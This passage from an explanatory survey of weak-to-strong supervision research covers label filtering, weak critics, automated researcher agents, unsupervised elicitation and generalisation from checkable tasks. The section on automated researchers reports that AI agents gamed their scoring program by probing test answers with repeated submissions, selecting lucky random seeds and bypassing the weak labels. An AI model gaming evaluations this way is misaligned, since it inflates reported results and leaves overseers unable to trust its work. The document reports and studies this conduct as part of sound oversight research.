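Surprisingly, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to do so.

### How people differ from small models

That last result may not hold for human supervisors. Burns and colleagues list two main ways their set-up differs from people supervising models more capable than themselves, and both could make the results too optimistic.

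The first is that human errors may be much easier to copy than a small model's. A language model's pretraining consists largely of predicting what people write, so it has already learned in detail how people judge things. It has had no such training on a small model's mistakes. Labels from people are therefore more likely to produce the human simulator from the diamond thought experiment, which reports what a person would conclude.

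The second is that the students had probably seen people perform these tasks. Simple science questions and their answers are common on the web, so the training text already contained the right behaviour for the weak labels to elicit. It can't contain examples of people doing tasks beyond human ability, so a model would have to acquire those abilities in some other way, and they might be harder to elicit. Burns and colleagues tried to address this by using an old image classifier to supervise newer vision models pretrained without labels. The students still did much better than their supervisor, though people are also good at recognising objects.

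They suggest having eight- or nine-year-old children label examples for a strong model, which would at least test human mistakes.

### Deciding which labels and supervisors to use

One way to limit copying is to remove the bad labels first. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, train a small network to read the weak model's internal activations and predict whether its label is right. The student then trains only on the labels that the network trusts most. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent:

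| Student and task | Before training | Randomly chosen weak labels | Most trusted weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B, general knowledge | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3-14B, general knowledge | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, competition mathematics | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |

Training on trusted labels worked about as well as training on correct ones. But in the second and third rows, random weak labels already produced most of the gain, so the filter made a large difference only in the first row.

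Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure recovery from the untrained student's score rather than the supervisor's. In the first row, their measure gives 12% for random labels and 96% for trusted ones. The supervisor there was right 43.1% of the time, so the PGR formula would give 0.83 for random labels and 0.99 for trusted ones, and the student would have had a PGR of 0.81 before any training. PGR can therefore count ability that the student already showed before training as a gain from weak labels.

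The filter also needs correct labels to learn from. For general knowledge, it learned from one collection of multiple-choice questions and then worked on others. It did worse when the format of the task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. For a task that resembles nothing people can label, there may be no suitable collection to learn from.

A developer with several weak supervisors has to choose among them as well, and the most accurate one isn't always the best teacher. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, split a supervisor's error into a part that the student can represent, and so inherits, and a part that it can't represent and filters out. In the simplest case, with errors measured as average squares,

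$$\text{supervisor's error} = e_{\text{in}} + e_{\text{out}} \qquad\qquad \text{student's error} = A + e_{\text{in}}$$

where A is the error the student would make even with perfect labels. Let A be 1. A supervisor with an inherited part of 1 and a filtered part of 9 has a total error of 10, but its student's error is only 2. A supervisor with an inherited part of 4 and no filtered part has a total error of 4, and its student's error is 5.

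Li and Cai prove that unlabelled data can't in general reveal which supervisor should get more weight. They construct two situations in which the supervisors' labels look identical, but the best weights in one are the reverse of those in the other. A few correct labels can distinguish the two. With m supervisors and n correct labels, the expected loss from choosing imperfect weights shrinks at least as fast as (m − 1)/n, however complex the student's representation is. The results cover only students that learn linearly, and every experiment is synthetic. Li and Cai leave open how often accuracy misleads in practice.

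### Weak critics

A weak supervisor may be more useful as a critic than as a source of labels. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a strong model answers a question, a weaker model comments on the answer, and the strong model revises it. The comment can be as general as a reminder to check a boundary case. CriticGPT uses the reverse arrangement, in which a capable model helps a weaker judge.

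Jin and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of up to 16 attempts succeeded. Because each revised answer requires the strong model to write two answers, eight revisions are a fairer match for 16 plain attempts:

| Test | 16 plain answers | 8 revised answers | 16 revised answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, science | 83.8% | 86.4% | 90.4% |
| IFEval, following instructions | 77.8% | 88.1% | 90.8% |
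| AIME 2024 and 2025, mathematics | 86.7% | 85.0% | 90.0% |

On that comparison, the critic helped a little in science and a lot with instructions, but didn't help in mathematics. The critic may account for less of the gain on instructions than it seems. When Jin and colleagues chose critiques that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, where they could find any, the result for 16 revised answers was still 88.0%. Revising seems to help with instructions whatever the critic writes, but the experiment didn't have the strong model revise its answer without a critique. In science, the bad critiques eliminated the whole gain.

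Jin and colleagues also train the strong model to give the improved answers without a critic. For this training, they keep only the critiques that lead to a correct revised answer, so this step needs the correct answers that weak supervision is supposed to do without.

### AI agents that search for better methods

In April 2026, Anthropic researchers had AI agents work on the problem. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a model with half a billion parameters to supervise one with 4 billion on judging which of two chatbot answers is better. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods, the best of which reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing their findings and code, and reached 0.97. The agents' 800 hours of work cost about $18,000, according to Anthropic's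 *Automated Alignment Researchers*.

One of the agents' leading methods, which scored 0.78, estimates how likely each weak label is to be right and corrects it accordingly. Suppose the strong model gives answer A an 80% chance of being better, and the weak supervisor, which is right 60% of the time on such examples, picks B. By Bayes' rule, the chance that A is better is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.4}{0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.6} \approx 0.73$$

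so the student trains towards A despite the label. If the supervisor were right 90% of the time, the figure would be 0.31 and the label would win. The method estimates the supervisor's reliability from signs such as its confidence, then repeats the calculation with the newly trained student's opinions.

The researchers tried this method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The gain was 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The pretrained model's preferences between answers were too weak to correct many labels, perhaps because the researchers asked for a one-token choice without reasoning first. They did not report a production test of the method that scored 0.97.

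The agents also gamed the measure in ways none of the researchers had predicted. They could submit predictions to a scoring program as often as they liked, so some agents changed their answer to a single test question and checked whether the score went up, which revealed the correct label. Others trained with many random seeds and kept the run that happened to score highest. On mathematics problems, agents noticed that the most common answer was usually right, and on programming problems they ran the code, so that neither the weak labels nor the student's knowledge mattered.

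The 0.97 is probably too high because of these repeated submissions, but the agents seem to have found real improvements, though ones that depend heavily on the models and data at hand. The researchers tested two of the agents' methods on mathematics and programming data that the agents hadn't used to develop them, allowing changes only to numerical settings. The best method worked on both, and the other worked only on mathematics.

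### Correct labels on easy problems

A developer can train a model on correct labels for easy problems, rather than flawed labels for hard ones, and hope that the skill carries over to the hard problems. This approach, called easy-to-hard transfer, avoids teaching the model its supervisor's mistakes. But the theorem by Friedl and colleagues showed that correct labels on easy cases can't determine what a model will do on cases where its evaluators would be wrong.

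Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested an extreme version. They trained a probe to tell true from false on statements that one number is larger than another, then used it to distinguish safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the probe ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the figure was only 67%, so the transfer depends on the model.

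### Elicitation without labels

It is also possible to use no labels whatever. In an earlier paper from Anthropic, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a pretrained model label a set of examples by searching for answers that fit together. Their method, internal coherence maximization, scores a complete set of labels D with

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \ln P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all the other labelled examples}\big) \;-\; I(D)$$

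The first term measures how well the model can predict each label y_i from the rest. I(D) counts logical contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both being marked true, and α sets the relative weight of the two terms.

A dataset might contain four claims to be labelled true or false: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. If the labels mark honesty and correct code as more harmless, the model can predict each label from the other three, perhaps with 90% probability, and the log probabilities sum to 4 × ln 0.9, or −0.42. If the labels mark honesty and cheating as more harmless, no single idea explains them. The model might then give each label a probability of only 40%, for a sum of −3.67.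 Marking every claim "true" would be just as predictable as the sensible labels, but the claims would contradict each other.

The search starts with about eight random labels. It then picks an example, gives it the label the model finds most likely, repairs any contradictions and usually keeps the change only if the score rises. At first it sometimes accepts a lower score so as not to get stuck. The finished labels can then serve as training data:

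| Task | Trained on the model's own labels | Trained on reference labels |
|---|---|---|
| Checking school mathematics | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's label per example) |
| Guessing whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) |

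People managed only about 60% on the last task, so their labels would have been a poor guide to what the model could do. Wen and colleagues also trained a reward model on 5,000 pairs labelled in this way, then used it to train an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4. On average, the assistant matched one trained with Anthropic's human labels. It was better at conversation and safety but worse at mathematics and code, though another of Anthropic's reward models, rather than people, judged the results.

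*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) attributes the supervision to pretraining, since no one supplies answers. In its account, a coherent set of answers is one that the pretrained model can describe briefly, so the search picks the explanation that is simplest given what the model learned in pretraining. This also explains why the method must fail on preferences that pretraining doesn't reflect. Wen and colleagues invented a person who likes a poem only if it mentions the sun and asked the model which poems were better. The labels it found were no better than guesses, because nothing in its pretraining data connects good poems with the sun.

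A more worrying failure occurs when another concept is more coherent than truth. Canavan and colleagues added a character to mathematics problems who agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random. Most methods, including those trained on easy labels, lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. When the prompt asked whether politicians' statements were factually correct, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning. In another test that mixed mathematics with political opinions that are neither true nor false, the methods were about as confident on the opinions as on the mathematics.

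In place of internal coherence maximization, Canavan and colleagues ran a related method that needs less compute and had produced labels of similar accuracy. Combining several methods helped only in some cases. They point out that such failures would go unnoticed in real use. Developers would see consistent, confident labels, and without correct answers they couldn't tell that the labels tracked politics.

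### From checkable tasks to fuzzy ones

The most ambitious form of transfer would train models on tasks with verifiable rewards, such as mathematics and programming, and rely on them to generalise to fuzzy tasks that people judge badly. Bowkis and colleagues attribute the optimistic view to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in a February 2026 interview. They summarise his view as being that continued reinforcement learning on an ever broader set of largely checkable tasks will carry over to other work, including work that is hard to supervise.

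Some evidence supports this. Models have repeatedly picked up skills that nobody trained directly, such as arithmetic in GPT-3 and following French instructions in InstructGPT, and current models write well even though no program can check whether writing is good. Bowkis and colleagues reply that writing is fuzzy but easy to supervise, because people can usually tell good prose from bad. Developers train models on human judgements of writing, or on the models' criticism of their own drafts, which explains the skill without any transfer from mathematics. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is consistent with their explanation, since training only on checkable tasks made it excellent at mathematics but left its open-ended answers far behind those of the final model, R1. But R1-Zero is only one model from early 2025, trained on a fairly narrow set of tasks, and Amodei's claim concerns training on a much broader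 set.

Their main objection is that nobody could confirm the transfer where it matters most, on tasks people can't judge. For example, developers might want a model that can design an experiment to reveal whether another model is honest. They could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, which a program can score. The model might get very good at this, but if the existing tests don't measure honesty properly, it will have learned to predict the results of flawed tests, and people who can't judge the new experiments won't notice. PGR can't be used to confirm the transfer either, because its formula includes a score on correct labels, which people can't provide for these tasks.

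Despite this argument, Amodei could still be right, and a model trained only on checkable work could turn out to have sound judgement on everything else. But developers would have little reason to rely on that judgement. Bowkis and colleagues see two ways forward. One is a theory of generalisation good enough to predict when a skill will carry over. The other is to find better ways of judging the hard task itself, which leads back to decomposition and debate.

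In the meantime, they suggest sandwiching-style experiments, or testing a model on research finished after its training data ends. For bus networks, a model whose training text stops ten years ago could forecast passenger numbers for networks that cities were then about to build, and its forecasts could be checked against the actual figures. Accurate forecasts would be evidence of transfer, at least to networks like those that cities have already tried.
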